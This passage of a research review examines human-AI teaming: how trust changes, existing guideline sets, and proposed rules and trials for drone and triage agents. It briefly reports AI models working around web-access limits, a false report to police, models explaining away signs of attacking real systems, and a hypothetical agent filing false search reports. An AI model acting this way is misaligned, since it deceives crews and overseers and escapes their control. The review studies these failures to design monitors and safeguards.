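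Most missions are also too short to show how trust develops. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025) criticises research that measures trust only once and overlooks how it changes as a system learns. Studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* give reasons to expect such changes. In one, people's trust dropped quickly when an AI became less accurate and recovered only partly when its accuracy returned. In simulated rescues, people used a drone's autonomous mode more as they got to know it. Another study found that people still misjudged an AI's strengths and weaknesses after repeated feedback. A crew that loses some trust in an agent in one afternoon might therefore regain it, or stop using the agent entirely, by the end of a season.

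Studies in which a hidden person plays the AI have a different problem, because that person understands the situation as people do and rarely makes the strange mistakes of a real AI. The performance gap in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* suggests that people may work less well with a partner merely because they believe it is a machine, though the hidden expert may also have behaved differently from an ordinary teammate. In either case, the result is weak evidence of how well a team with a working AI would perform.

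The evidence also comes from few places. The table in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* lists 104 studies, of which 65 are from the United States, nine are from Asia, and none are from Africa or Latin America. Culture could plausibly affect both trust and ethics, for instance because people differ in how openly they contradict a superior or how they rank loyalty against rules. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* found that humanlike design affected engagement and trust differently across countries. A guideline based on American teams may need to be tested again elsewhere, especially if it concerns the AI's manner or persona.

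The dependence on one research group matters most for ethics, because any peculiarity of that group's tasks affects a large share of the evidence. If another laboratory repeated the forty-team experiment with its own task, the result would add more than a fourth study by the same group on its own testbed.

Finally, few of these experiments used a current language-model agent in a team. Tielman and colleagues describe the study of trust in human-AI teams as still new, and most existing studies were designed around scripted agents. Research on generative AI is now much more extensive, but it mostly measures what one person produces with an assistant. Interviews such as those by Qadri and colleagues cover agents used in real teams, but they don't measure performance.

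Using a real agent would make experiments on ethical violations harder to run. If an agent broke a rule in 5% of missions, forty teams with three missions each would produce about six violations, far too few to compare an apology with a denial. Researchers could choose situations in which the agent is more likely to break a rule, as developers do in safety tests, or keep scripting the violation and let the model handle everything else. Scripting would still let them compare equal numbers of teams, but it wouldn't show how often the agent breaks rules by itself.

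## Existing guidelines and how they were made and tested

Several groups have already written guidelines for people who build AI teammates and can't wait for complete evidence. Some sets start from an argument about what an ethical team is, some summarise studies and expert opinion, and others come from institutions that buy, test or approve systems. None of their published descriptions reports an experiment comparing teams that followed the guidelines with teams that didn't. The sets differ a lot in how much evidence went into them and how easily a designer could discover that a rule is wrong.

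### A team outlook that the AI adopts

In *Modeling and Guiding the Creation of Ethical Human-AI Teams* (2021), Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues developed a theoretical model from a literature review. In their model, every member, including the AI, brings an ethical outlook to the team. Members show it in the principles they voice in ordinary conversation and in how they do their work. Over time the outlooks merge into one team outlook, which influences each member. The AI should therefore be able to adapt to the outlook of the team it joins.

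Adaptation is attractive because a crew and an agent that weigh risks alike have less to disagree about. Two of the model's four creators worked on the forty-team experiment, but it doesn't test the model because the scripted teammate didn't adapt to anyone.

The model has a problem when the team's shared outlook is bad. Suppose the navigator and the photographer have got used to marking a valley as searched after flying over half of it, and a new agent joins that reports only what it has photographed. Flathmann and colleagues give no formula for how outlooks merge, but a simple one shows the problem. Each member has a score for willingness to file a false report, from 0 (never) to 10 (always). The navigator starts at 8, the photographer at 6 and the agent at 0, and after each mission every member moves halfway towards the team's average. The average stays at 4.7, and all three scores approach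 it. The people have improved, but the agent now files false reports too. If the agent stays at 0 instead, the average falls after every mission, and the people slowly approach 0 as well.

Real people might switch off an agent that never gives way, so its good influence is far from certain, but its own reports would stay accurate.

Flathmann and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want requirements set from outside the team, including AI ethics courses for its human members, a common ethical baseline, and an evaluation of the team's work against both its own standards and external regulations. These measures would fix the model if the baseline limited how far the agent could adapt and the external rules overrode the team's own. An evaluator would also need evidence that the crew had not written, such as the flight track, because the false reports alone would appear to be in order.

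The model also predicts that teams will develop mutual trust and a shared outlook whether or not they are ethical, although both will be of lower quality in unethical teams. Members of an unethical team may therefore trust each other a good deal, so high trust is a poor sign that a team is ethical.

A related paper, *Adaptive Autonomy as a Means for Implementing Shared Ethics in Human-AI Teams*, proposes giving the agent an ethical code that helps it decide when to act alone and when to hand control back. For example, the drone agent might ask before it films a private garden. That part is useful and easy to test. But the agent also keeps updating the code from what it observes in the team, so it could learn from this crew to count a half-covered valley as fully covered. A safer version would have a fixed core, such as a ban on false reports, and let the agent learn only the rest, such as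 how much risk to the aircraft the crew accepts.

Researchers could compare an agent that adapts fully with one that has a fixed core by giving each to different crews. Paying crews for each valley they mark as searched would encourage false reports, which a referee would count.

### From 481 recommendations to 24 guidelines

In *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams*, Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2026) give an unusually full account of how they turned research into guidelines for teams of people and agents built on large language models (LLMs).

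The first step was a workshop for 15 experts, about half of them specialists in AI and the rest in how people work with it. The experts watched a video of OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on websites, and imagined working for a company that wanted a similar agent with better teamwork. They then turned existing general guidelines into requirements for that product. They wanted the agent to state its abilities at the start, ask when it was unsure, and have safeguards against payments and changes to files. One expert did not want "an explanation for every click".

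The experts also noticed that the existing guidelines were mostly about the AI. They asked for guidelines that also cover the people and their organisation, address people and agents separately because their positions in a team are unequal, and account for how a team changes over time.

Next, Yurrita and colleagues searched a computing database for empirical studies of people working with language models. They found 241 papers, kept 93 and extracted 481 recommendations, many of which overlapped. When a paper made no recommendation, they derived one from its results. For instance, they based "Embed emotional intelligence in AI characters" on one paper's qualitative findings.

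This step can make a finding look firmer than it is, because a suggestion from one study becomes an instruction that no longer shows whether the study had a dozen participants or a thousand. Most of the studies also weren't about teams with agents. Operator had only come out in January 2025 and there was little research on such teams, so Yurrita and colleagues searched more broadly for work on people and language models.

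Yurrita and colleagues then grouped the recommendations by content, assigned each one to whoever could best act on it, and matched them to stages in the life of a team. This produced 27 guidelines. Ten more experts evaluated them, five in a survey and five while thinking aloud. Each expert read about something going wrong between a person and an AI assistant for health, coding, legal work or travel, and used the guidelines to suggest actions that might have prevented it. Afterward, the researchers merged three pairs of similar guidelines, which left 24.

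The guidelines address the agent, the person who works with it, the team designer and the organisation. The agent should "Maintain straightforward action-oriented communication", which a developer can build in through training or standing instructions. The person should "Leverage prompting strategies for output verification", for example by asking the drone agent which parts of a valley it has no pictures of. The team designer, whose job resembles a manager's, should make agents modular so the team can rearrange them. The organisation should "Periodically audit human-LLM teams".

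The guidelines also follow five stages, although the last two in fact continue throughout.

| Stage | What the team does | One of the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Early stages | Settles its structure and learns what each member can do | "Inform your teammate about your capabilities and limitations" |
| Active collaboration | Plans, coordinates tasks, checks results and monitors progress | "Course-correct LLM agents that stray from team goals" |
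| Completion | Finishes the task and prepares for the next one | "Document learnings from completed human-LLM agent teamwork" |
| Continuous learning | Improves through feedback | "Learn from past interactions and feedback" |
| Affect management | Deals with emotions and relationships | "Adapt to human's emotional needs when appropriate" |

The experts found all the guidelines relevant to the coding and legal assistants, with only minor doubts. They had more objections in the consumer scenarios, especially for the travel assistant, where some rated the guidelines on strategy, coordination, completion and affect as not relevant. One expert asked, "Who is the team here?", since it could be the customer or a customer-service team. The experts saw these scenarios as one-off interactions, while the guidelines describe a team that keeps working together and so needs to settle roles and learn for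 the next project, which someone booking a single trip does not.

Some people who use an agent at work may need the same guidelines as consumers. Volunteers who first use the drone agent on the night of a search are, like the travel customer, new to the agent. They would need the guidelines about stating limits and communicating clearly much more than those about learning from past projects.

Some of the experts' objections are more informative than their ratings. The experts feared that step-by-step explanations would make people rely on the agent too much, so Yurrita and colleagues replaced "explanations" with "information" in one guideline. This change does little to solve the problem, because a list of sources can reassure users as much as an explanation does, even if they never open the sources. The experts also doubted that agents should have emotional intelligence at all, so the guideline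 on emotional needs now ends with "when appropriate". Designers can't test that rule until someone decides when it is appropriate. One expert liked the idea of a database of failures but said that "people tend to write really bad documentation".

The guidelines for the agent also assume that the model can follow them. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They describe LLM agents as only weakly controllable and suggest adding outside controls, such as specialised agents that monitor whether the others keep to the team's norms. The Claude models that worked around limits on their web access show why outside controls matter, since an instruction in a prompt doesn't block a model from acting against it.

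The biggest gap is in ethics. In their short form, none of the 24 guidelines covers what an agent should do when an order conflicts with a moral norm or after making a false report. The closest guideline is about agents that stray from team goals, but it would not help if the crew's goal were to mark every valley as searched by dark.

### Helping people judge the agent correctly

*Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design* (Jelínek, Schlicker and de Visser, 2025) has the narrower aim of helping people assess a system's trustworthiness accurately. People cannot observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, such as how confident a message sounds. They can rely on the system at the right moments only if they infer correctly. The guidelines should therefore lead designers to make the relevant cues available.

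The guidelines draw on psychology, ethics, automation research and the study of conversation. One idea from the study of conversation is common ground, the knowledge that both partners know they share. Another is the philosopher Paul Grice's set of maxims for cooperative speakers, who should be truthful, relevant and clear, and say as much as the listener needs. In the drone crew, the agent meets these maxims when it reports "Gusts at 30 knots, my limit is 35." "Monitoring conditions" may be equally true, but it does not help the navigator decide whether to trust the agent with the next ridge.

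An uncertainty cue helps only if it tends to mark the agent's errors. Suppose the agent screens 100 pictures, gets 80 right and marks 25 of its verdicts as uncertain. If 15 of its 20 errors are among those 25, a photographer who checks the marked pictures and judges them all correctly raises the total to 95. If the agent marks 25 verdicts at random, about five errors will be among them, and checking them raises the total only to 85. The two versions look the same on screen, and users might well rate them as equally transparent.

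Jelínek and colleagues derived their guidelines from existing literature and suggest that the guidelines could also be used to evaluate systems already in use. Such an evaluation would have to count errors as well as cues. Their approach has an advantage over trying to raise trust, because an honest cue sometimes lowers trust. It is less suited to ethical violations, because an agent that conceals an unsearched valley is unlikely to mark its own report as doubtful.

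Broader sets of guidelines are often harder to test. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), a study of how people experience autonomous vehicles, organised its analysis around guidelines based on the European Union's principles for trustworthy AI. They range from privacy to a positive experience, and one calls for "the appropriate level of human likeness". That wording is vague enough that the designers of both Bailey's warm Pixie and the plain AI could claim to have followed it.

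### Checking guidelines against real problems

*Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) describes a stricter check than asking experts for ratings. Herrmann and others had collected 173 principles from 17 papers on subjects such as job design, privacy and computer-supported work, and grouped them into 13 categories. They then tried to assign 306 problems from 13 real cases, in areas such as health care, manufacturing and education, to these categories, looking for gaps where a problem fitted no category and overlaps where it fitted several. They ended up with eight heuristics, or rules of thumb.

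This method can reveal real problems that a set of guidelines misses and that a panel that likes the guidelines might never notice. It can't show that following the guidelines would have prevented those problems. Only one of the 13 cases involved AI, so Herrmann took the additions on AI from 18 papers about human-centred AI. One addition is that colleagues, as well as the system itself, should help explain what an AI does.

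Developers' incident records could now supply the missing AI cases. For example, Yurrita and colleagues' guideline on audits would apply to the two months it took to detect and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The guideline on agents that stray from team goals does not fit the other incidents well, because a model that works around a restriction can still be pursuing its assigned task.

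### An engineering guide and a research agenda

*Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, by McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, is for engineers who have to turn general advice into requirements. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, produced the guide and based it on a literature search from 2016 and 2017. Its ten themes include observability, predictability, directability, adaptability, common ground and calibrated trust. It also contains a method for interviewing users, instructions for planning the interview sessions, and general requirements that engineers can adapt to their own system.

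For the drone, an engineer might start from the theme of predictability and interview navigators about past searches. If several said they lost track of the aircraft behind ridges, the engineer could require the agent to send its next three waypoints before it loses radio contact. Few other sets of guidelines show so clearly how to turn a general theme into a testable requirement. But the guide's evidence predates today's language models, and ethics is not among its ten themes, so an engineer who followed it might never ask a navigator what the agent should refuse to do.

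In 2022, the National Academies committee set research objectives rather than design rules. It argued that transparency and explanations must be combined with directability, meaning that teammates can influence one another's behaviour. An agent that explains its route but doesn't let teammates change it would fail this standard. The committee also noted that explanations aren't always necessary or even possible, since people work well with animals that cannot give any.

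The committee also questioned the assumption in most research on trust that team members share a goal. In a fast-changing operation, what a crew wants can conflict with what the wider organisation needs, and an AI that adapts to its crew, as Flathmann and colleagues propose, would then favour the crew's goals. The committee explicitly presents much of this as opinion, which is reasonable in a research agenda, but a designer who cites the report to support a rule is citing expert judgement.

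### Aviation and defence rules in 2026

European aviation has made considerable progress towards formal rules for AI teammates. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency divides AI systems into four levels (EASA, 2026). Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without interacting with the user, and Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems cooperate with people and take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention in real time. The drone agent would be at Level 2 while the navigator can step in, and close to Level 3 once it disappears behind the ridge.

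EASA introduced human-AI teaming into its guidance in a March 2024 concept paper, as part of Level 2. The table shows the status of the agency's documents as of September 2026.

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance for Levels 1 and 2 | Published in March 2024 |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026; EASA's replies pending |
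| Second proposal | Application of these specifications to individual areas of aviation | Planned for 2026; still to come |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Guidance on Level 3 and on more AI techniques | Published in June 2026; comments closed in August |

EASA says the first proposal responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers human factors and ethics as well as technical assurance, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the second will adapt the framework to particular areas. The agency's guidance already extends beyond teaming to Level 3 operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

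EASA's advice on the human role fits the experiments well. The agency writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and wants authorities to ask whether the role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. It also proposes that an AI tool may not need formal approval if its users fully and independently verify its output. Regulators should apply that exemption strictly and should not count routine approval as independent verification, because overseers in the delivery-drone experiment hardly ever used their power to refuse.

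The framework draws on public consultations, EASA's survey of aviation professionals and a research project on machine-learning models. The project examined whether data are complete and whether models stay reliable in new conditions. This kind of evidence is more informative about the model than about the crew. Consultation may show that a rule is unworkable for airlines, but it won't show whether pilots who follow the rule notice more of the AI's mistakes.

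The US Department of Defense's guidebook on testing systems during development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), lists calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test. Under its guidance, testers should also check that a requirement can be tested in practice as well as in principle. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent makes a false report in fewer than one in 1,000 missions would take about 3,000 missions with no false reports. No search team could fly that many, so the requirement would have to rely on simulation or on a technical barrier, such as an automatic check of each report against the flight track.

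The tools for testing teams are also incomplete. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. Existing pilot rating scales assess the person and the machine together, so the pilot's skill and judgement affect the result. An excellent pilot can compensate for a poor agent, and the same agent might get a lower rating with an average pilot.

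### Where the guidelines agree and conflict

Most of the guideline sets agree that people should know an agent's limits, be able to redirect or stop it, and receive training. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sets had been developed independently, because they share sources. Jelínek and colleagues and the National Academies committee both start from Lee and See's account of trust, and the experts in Yurrita and colleagues' workshop worked from earlier guidelines.

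The most serious conflict is over how much an agent may change. Yurrita and colleagues want it to learn from past interactions, Flathmann and colleagues want it to adapt to the team's ethics, and Herrmann wants the whole system to keep evolving with as few strict rules as possible. EASA, however, wants control over the system's configuration and evidence that the system works within a declared range of conditions. Each adaptation makes the agent less like the one that passed the test. A workable compromise would let the drone agent freely adjust the length and timing of its messages, but require a new test before anyone changes its wind limits or reporting rules.

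Explanations are a second point of conflict. Workshop participants and regulators want them, but some of the experts who evaluated the 24 guidelines feared they would lead to overreliance. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario experiment, an explanation reduced trust in an AI that had lied. Rules that require an agent to state its reasons may also fail if those reasons don't match what it does.

Herrmann points out a further contradiction. Some guidelines call for an AI to offer several outputs so that people can choose, while others require accuracy and correctness. For the drone crew, which guideline to follow depends on the question. Offering two possible routes gives the navigator a choice, and in the delivery-drone experiment a second option was enough to preserve people's sense of responsibility. But two different answers about whether the battery will last until the drone gets home would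 be useless unless the agent is uncertain.

The sets also differ on how the agent should interact with people. Yurrita and colleagues want it to adapt to people's emotional needs, at least sometimes. Herrmann warns that AI which imitates human beings must not disturb communication between people. A drone agent may help by comforting an exhausted photographer, but the navigator also needs to know that the photographer is exhausted.

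### Why expert approval is not a test

Ratings of clarity and relevance show whether experts understand a guideline and think it has to do with the problem, but not whether following it makes the problem rarer. "Always explain your actions" would probably get high ratings for both, even though it is poor advice for an agent working with a busy crew.

The evaluation by Yurrita and colleagues was also small. They discarded one survey because its quality had dropped, probably from fatigue, which left nine experts for four scenarios. The experts rated groups of guidelines, not individual ones. Even if five experts all call a group relevant, the share of all such experts who agree could be slightly under half. Yurrita and colleagues recruited the participants through their own networks, and all 25 experts in the two rounds worked at academic institutions. They acknowledge most of these limits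 and call the guidelines a starting point.

The main problem, which a larger panel would not solve, is that the experts knew what had gone wrong before they looked for a guideline that might have prevented it. That is much easier than preventing a failure nobody has described yet. The study also had no group that suggested actions without the guidelines. Experts in human-AI teaming can probably think of sensible precautions by themselves, so we can't tell from the study how many of their ideas came from the guidelines.

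To test a set of guidelines fully, researchers would give it to some designers and not to others, let both groups build agents, and compare the teams that use them. This would be expensive because it takes many teams to detect a small effect. Suppose half of the designers who receive the guidelines build a better agent as a result, and a better agent raises the team score by 0.4 standard deviations. The average gain is then only 0.2 standard deviations, and detecting it reliably takes about 392 teams in each group. If ten teams use each designer's agent, teams with the same designer's agent will tend to have similar scores. A correlation of 0.1 between those scores gives a design effect of 1.9, which raises the number needed to about 745 teams in each group.

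Testing the two steps separately takes fewer resources. Researchers can first check whether designers who receive a guideline build different agents, which requires no teams. They can then build one agent that follows the guideline and one that doesn't, and compare the teams that work with each. Detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 98 teams in each group. That is still far more than any of the experiments on unethical teammates had, so nobody will test 24 guidelines this way soon. The best guidelines to start with are those the sets disagree on, such as whether an agent should adapt to its crew, because the results would change what designers do.

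## From findings to a guideline: two worked examples

A finding about volunteers and a scripted teammate needs a lot of work before it can become a rule for an agent that flies a real drone. A designer can do that work in five steps.

1. State the finding and its scope, including who took part, for how long, and what played the AI.
2. Name the value that the rule should serve, which may be trust, trustworthiness, performance or lawful conduct.
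3. Write the rule.
4. Turn the rule into a requirement for one system, with a test that the system could fail.
5. List the conditions under which designers should drop the rule.

The second step is easy to skip. Most of the experiments measured trust, so a rule taken directly from their results will tend to raise trust whether or not the agent deserves it. The fifth step keeps a rule from staying in use after its evidence is out of date, since much of that evidence comes from scripts and old language models.

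Published methods cover parts of this process. *Trustworthy Human-Autonomy Teaming for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (2024) uses value sensitive design, which derives a system's features from the values it should respect. MITRE's engineering guide helps with the fourth step. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) discusses the evidence a system needs before it goes into use, and reproduces a US military risk matrix that combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. In the matrix, a catastrophic failure is a serious risk even when its likelihood is "remote", and it is never a low risk. A false report that leaves a hiker to die in an unsearched valley is a catastrophic failure, so the test for it should be much stricter than a test of message length. No experiment has compared designers who follow the five steps with designers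 who don't.

### An apology after an ethical violation

The rule that an AI teammate should apologise after an ethical violation has little support as a way to restore trust, though many people would apply the same rule to a human colleague. In two short studies with volunteers, a simulated teammate's apologies did not restore trust, although in one of them the teammate committed another violation after apologising.

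The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment with 240 people, apparently the one by Esterwood and Robert, in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all fell short after a robot's third mistake. Designers also have no agreed theory to rely on. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) calls the field's "current atheoretical approach" unsustainable and proposes a model that may explain some of the conflicting results.

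Even an apology that restored trust might be a bad idea. In the Hawaii experiment by Schelble and colleagues, trust in the AI returned to its first-mission level by the third mission, even though the unethical AI had behaved unethically in every mission. A designer who had added an apology and measured only trust could have mistaken this recovery for a success.

After a violation, the crew needs a chance to undo the harm and some protection against a repeat. The value to serve is therefore trustworthiness, which requires a different rule. The agent should stop what it was doing, report what it did, and hand authority back to a named person.

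This rule rests on safety reasoning, and no repair experiment supports it. Whatever led to the violation is probably still there, so an agent that carries on may repeat it. The crew can't send anyone to the valley unless they know it wasn't searched. A person who has the facts can decide which tasks the agent may keep. In the definition Hobbs and colleagues use, a system's trustworthiness depends on how much authority it has and what its actions could cause. If the drone agent loses the right to mark valleys as searched, the crew depends less on its honesty and can still have it fly. The report may well lower the crew's trust in the agent, which is appropriate.

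A drone that simply stops will fall out of the sky, so "stop" in the rule has to mean a safe state chosen in advance, such as hovering or flying home. Tielman and colleagues add that people must be able to stop a system even when they are stressed or anxious, which rules out a stop button three menus deep. The navigator can't steer by hand behind a ridge, so the agent has to hand back the decisions and keep flying. Something outside the agent also has to detect violations that need reporting, because an agent that has just lied is unlikely to report it, and in Anthropic's incidents the models explained away the signs that they were attacking real systems.

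For the drone, the requirement might be that if the agent marks a valley as searched when its pictures cover less than 95% of the ground, a separate monitor withdraws the mark within five seconds and shows the navigator the missing area. The monitor also blocks the agent from marking more valleys until the navigator lifts the block.

Engineers can test the monitor by planting 300 false reports in simulated flights. If it catches all of them, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of reports of that kind. They should also feed it 300 honest reports and count the false alarms. They should then ask navigators in a simulator to point out which ground is still unsearched, to check that the navigators understand the alerts.

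Designers should drop or rewrite the rule if simulations show that stopping does more harm than carrying on, as it might while the drone is lighting a path for a rescue party. They should also reconsider it if navigators get so used to false alarms that they lift the block without looking. Each new version of the agent needs a new round of tests. In the NASA practice that Hobbs and colleagues describe, engineers qualify a design only once unless it changes.

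The agent may still apologize, as long as the report comes first and the apology doesn't promise a change that nobody has made. If a trial showed that apologies help crews work with an agent after engineers have corrected its fault, designers would have a reason to require an apology.

### Matching the agent to its partner's values

The second candidate rule is "match the AI's values to its human partner's". *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) shows what that can do. The system adjusts a language model to a chosen attribute through the model's instructions. In one case, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The unadjusted model treats the thief first because the thief is hurt worse. When set to a high level of "moral desert", it treats the other person first because that person has more "moral merit".

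Judging by the In the Moment studies, a medic who ranks patients by merit would probably trust the second version more and prefer to delegate to it.

Those studies measured trust and willingness to delegate, based on records of decisions. Turek goes further and presents the alignment score as a method for establishing "appropriate trust". The thief's case shows why the score can't do this alone. Suppose engineers match one copy of the AI to a medic who ranks patients by merit, and a second copy to a medic who ranks them by injury. Both copies can get a perfect score while treating the two patients in opposite orders. If the worse injury should come first, only the second copy deserves the trust it gets.

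In war, Article 12 of the *1949 Geneva Convention I* allows only urgent medical reasons to set the order of treatment and forbids adverse distinctions based on sex, race, nationality, religion, political opinions or anything similar. A medic's choice of settings cannot override this law.

The Convention doesn't cover a thief hit by a car in peacetime. In that case, professional ethics, local law and the hospital's triage rules set the limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists respect for medical ethics and care without discrimination among the duties of medical personnel in war, so legal and professional limits overlap a good deal.

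A better rule is to match the agent to its partner only where the law and professional standards leave a choice. Of the attributes that McVay and colleagues measured, this rules out merit and affiliation if they would change who gets treated first. Dstl describes affiliation as a preference between casualties with comparable injuries, which is less alarming than passing over someone who is worse hurt. But a medic can break that tie with a neutral rule, such as treating the nearest casualty first, without considering affiliation.

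Engineers can test the limit with pairs of cases that are identical except for one detail that must not count, such as the casualty's uniform or blame for the accident. The order of treatment must stay the same within each pair. If it does in all of 600 pairs, engineers can be 95% confident that such details change fewer than 0.5% of comparable decisions. They have to run the test at every setting a user can choose, because an agent that is impartial by default may not be impartial at "high merit". The system built by Ravichandran and colleagues is convenient for this because it can show two configurations' answers side by side.

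An agent that treated patients in alphabetical order would also pass, so trauma doctors need to check separately that an agent's decisions are medically sound. Engineers should also check that the matching works. In the triage tests by Ravichandran and colleagues, instructions raised the average share of choices that fitted the target from about 50% to between 66% and 75%, depending on the language model. Current models may do better, but a medic who asks for a matched agent shouldn't assume they have one.

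The rule also assumes that the agent has one partner. If two medics share an agent and disagree about when to look for more casualties, designers should drop the matching and have the agent present the choice to both. They should also drop the matching if people check a matched agent's advice less carefully and accept more faulty advice.

### A calibration example

This example uses invented figures to show how trust in an agent can fail to match its safety. Suppose a triage agent makes 100 recommendations. Eighty are ordinary, such as which dressing to use, and 10% of these are faulty. The other 20 are ethically loaded, such as whether to treat an enemy soldier before a comrade, and 40% of these are faulty. That makes eight faulty recommendations of each kind, or 16 in all, and 84 sound ones.

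If people accept 85% of everything, they accept 13.6 faulty recommendations on average and reject 12.6 sound ones. Now suppose the agent attaches a warning to the loaded cases, and people who see it accept only 40% of the faulty recommendations and 70% of the sound ones. The number of faulty ones that pass falls to

0.85 × 8 + 0.40 × 8 = 10,

and the number of sound ones that people reject rises to

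0.15 × 72 + 0.30 × 12 = 14.4.

The table adds three other invented possibilities.

| What people do | Faulty advice accepted (of 16) | Sound advice rejected (of 84) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 85% of everything | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| Accept 95% of everything because the agent shares their values | 15.2 | 4.2 |
| Heed a warning and judge the loaded cases well | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Heed a warning but accept 58% of the loaded cases at random | 11.4 | 15.8 |
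| Distrust the agent generally and accept 62.5% of everything | 10.0 | 31.5 |

The matched agent scores highest on trust and accepted advice, but people also accept the most faulty advice from it. General distrust leads people to reject as much faulty advice as the good warning does, but it also makes them reject more than twice as much sound advice.

The warning prevents 3.6 acceptances of faulty recommendations but causes 1.8 rejections of sound ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than half as much harm as a wrong rejection. That is probably true when the faulty recommendation would have casualties treated in an unlawful order. It may not be true when a rejection makes a casualty wait while two medics argue.

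The example assumes that the agent can tell which cases are loaded and that people will accept ordinary advice as often as before, and both assumptions are shaky. Harvard D3 describes a study in which recruiters with a visibly flawed AI stayed vigilant and spent more time on each application, while those with a better AI worked faster and delegated more. If engineers improve the triage agent, people may check it less and lose some of the gain. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* therefore advises firms to evaluate people and the AI together as well as the model alone.

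### The missing trial

No experiment described so far shows how people treat faulty, ethically loaded advice after weeks of working with a real AI teammate. Research on nursing has a similar gap. The scoping review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on systems that met its criteria for agentic AI. Only two evaluated nurses and AI in live work, and the review found no empirical evaluation of accountability or redress after an AI error.

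In *Four Aspirations for Evaluating AI-Infused Technologies*, Morey, Jalaeian and colleagues (2026) review ways to find the risks of these technologies before anyone gets hurt. They draw on research into how experts make decisions in real work to discuss the benefits and drawbacks of 11 choices about method. They want evaluations to be integrated, naturalistic, grounded and pattern-centred. For a triage agent, this could mean testing the medics and the agent together, using realistic work, basing the cases on real incidents, and looking for the kinds of cases in which teams fail instead of reporting only an average.

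A suitable trial would put teams of two medics and a working AI agent through three simulated triage sessions a week for four weeks. Researchers would randomly assign whole teams to an agent that warns about ethically loaded cases or to the same agent without warnings. The main outcome would be the share of faulty, ethically loaded recommendations that a team accepts. A panel that doesn't know which teams got warnings would decide in advance which recommendations are faulty, using the law and the medical service's rules.

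The faults should come from the agent itself. Researchers could run it on a few thousand cases beforehand, pick out those where it gives bad advice, and mix them with cases it handles well. Every team would then see the same saved recommendations. This is somewhat less realistic, because the agent can't adapt its advice to the team, but researchers don't have to script a violation or wait months for one to occur.

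By the power formula given earlier, the trial needs about 64 teams in each arm to reliably detect an effect of half a standard deviation. If one team in five drops out over the four weeks, researchers have to recruit 80 teams per arm, or 320 medics total. They will probably need to use several military bases or training hospitals, and to test both versions of the agent at each so that differences between sites don't distort the comparison.

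A longer trial also makes the measurement more precise. With 20 recommendations per session and the fault rates of the calibration example, a team would meet about 19 faulty loaded recommendations in 12 sessions, but only about five in three. Suppose that teams accept 60% of these on average, and that their underlying rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Chance has more influence on a score based on fewer cases, so half a standard deviation of the measured rates is about 13 points with five cases per team and about 9 points with 19. The same 64 teams per arm could therefore detect a smaller change in the longer trial.

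Researchers would also have to count the sound recommendations that teams reject, because otherwise a warning that made people refuse everything would seem successful. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* suggests other "balancing outcomes", such as response time, workload, alert burden and overrides. It also points to SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI, guidance for medical AI studies that emphasises who the users are and how the system fits into their work. A weekly trust questionnaire would show whether trust falls along with the acceptance of faulty advice.

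A trial like this can give designers reason to drop a rule as well as to keep it. If the confidence interval ruled out a fall of 9 points or more in how often people accept faulty advice, the warning would probably not be worth the extra alerts. A second trial could compare a matched agent with an unmatched one in the same way.

### The ethics of staging violations

Researchers who stage an ethical violation usually deceive participants about what the AI is or why it misbehaved. In Dstl's trial, medics learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. A short deception with a proper explanation at the end may be acceptable if there is no other way to answer the research question. A four-week deception is harder to defend, because people come to depend on a teammate and may feel foolish or used when they learn the truth.

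The proposed trial avoids most of this. The agent and its faults are real, and participants can agree beforehand to work with an agent that sometimes gives unlawful or unethical advice, without knowing when. This notice will probably make them warier than they would be in service, so the acceptance rates may be too low. But both arms get the same notice, so the comparison between them remains fair.

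Some violations can't be studied this way. An agent may almost never lie to its crew unprompted, and researchers who instruct it to lie are deceiving people again. They should do so only in short simulations, with approval from an ethics committee, and should fully explain the deception to participants the same day.

Tielman and colleagues suggest penalty points for wrong decisions. They note that trust hardly matters where nothing is at risk, yet researchers have to keep the risk to participants as low as possible. A triage trial can use points and simulated casualties, but a simulated death can still upset a medic who has seen real ones, so participants need to be able to leave at any time without harming their careers. The agent has to run without access to real systems, and someone should check that it is disconnected, because a configuration error had left the connection open in the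 incidents that Anthropic reported.

Working medics also risk learning something false. After a month of accepting bad advice, a medic could carry the habit over to real patients, so researchers should go through the faulty recommendations with participants before their next shift, even during the trial. These reviews will help both groups get better at spotting faults, so the warning may look less useful than it would be to a crew that never gets such feedback.
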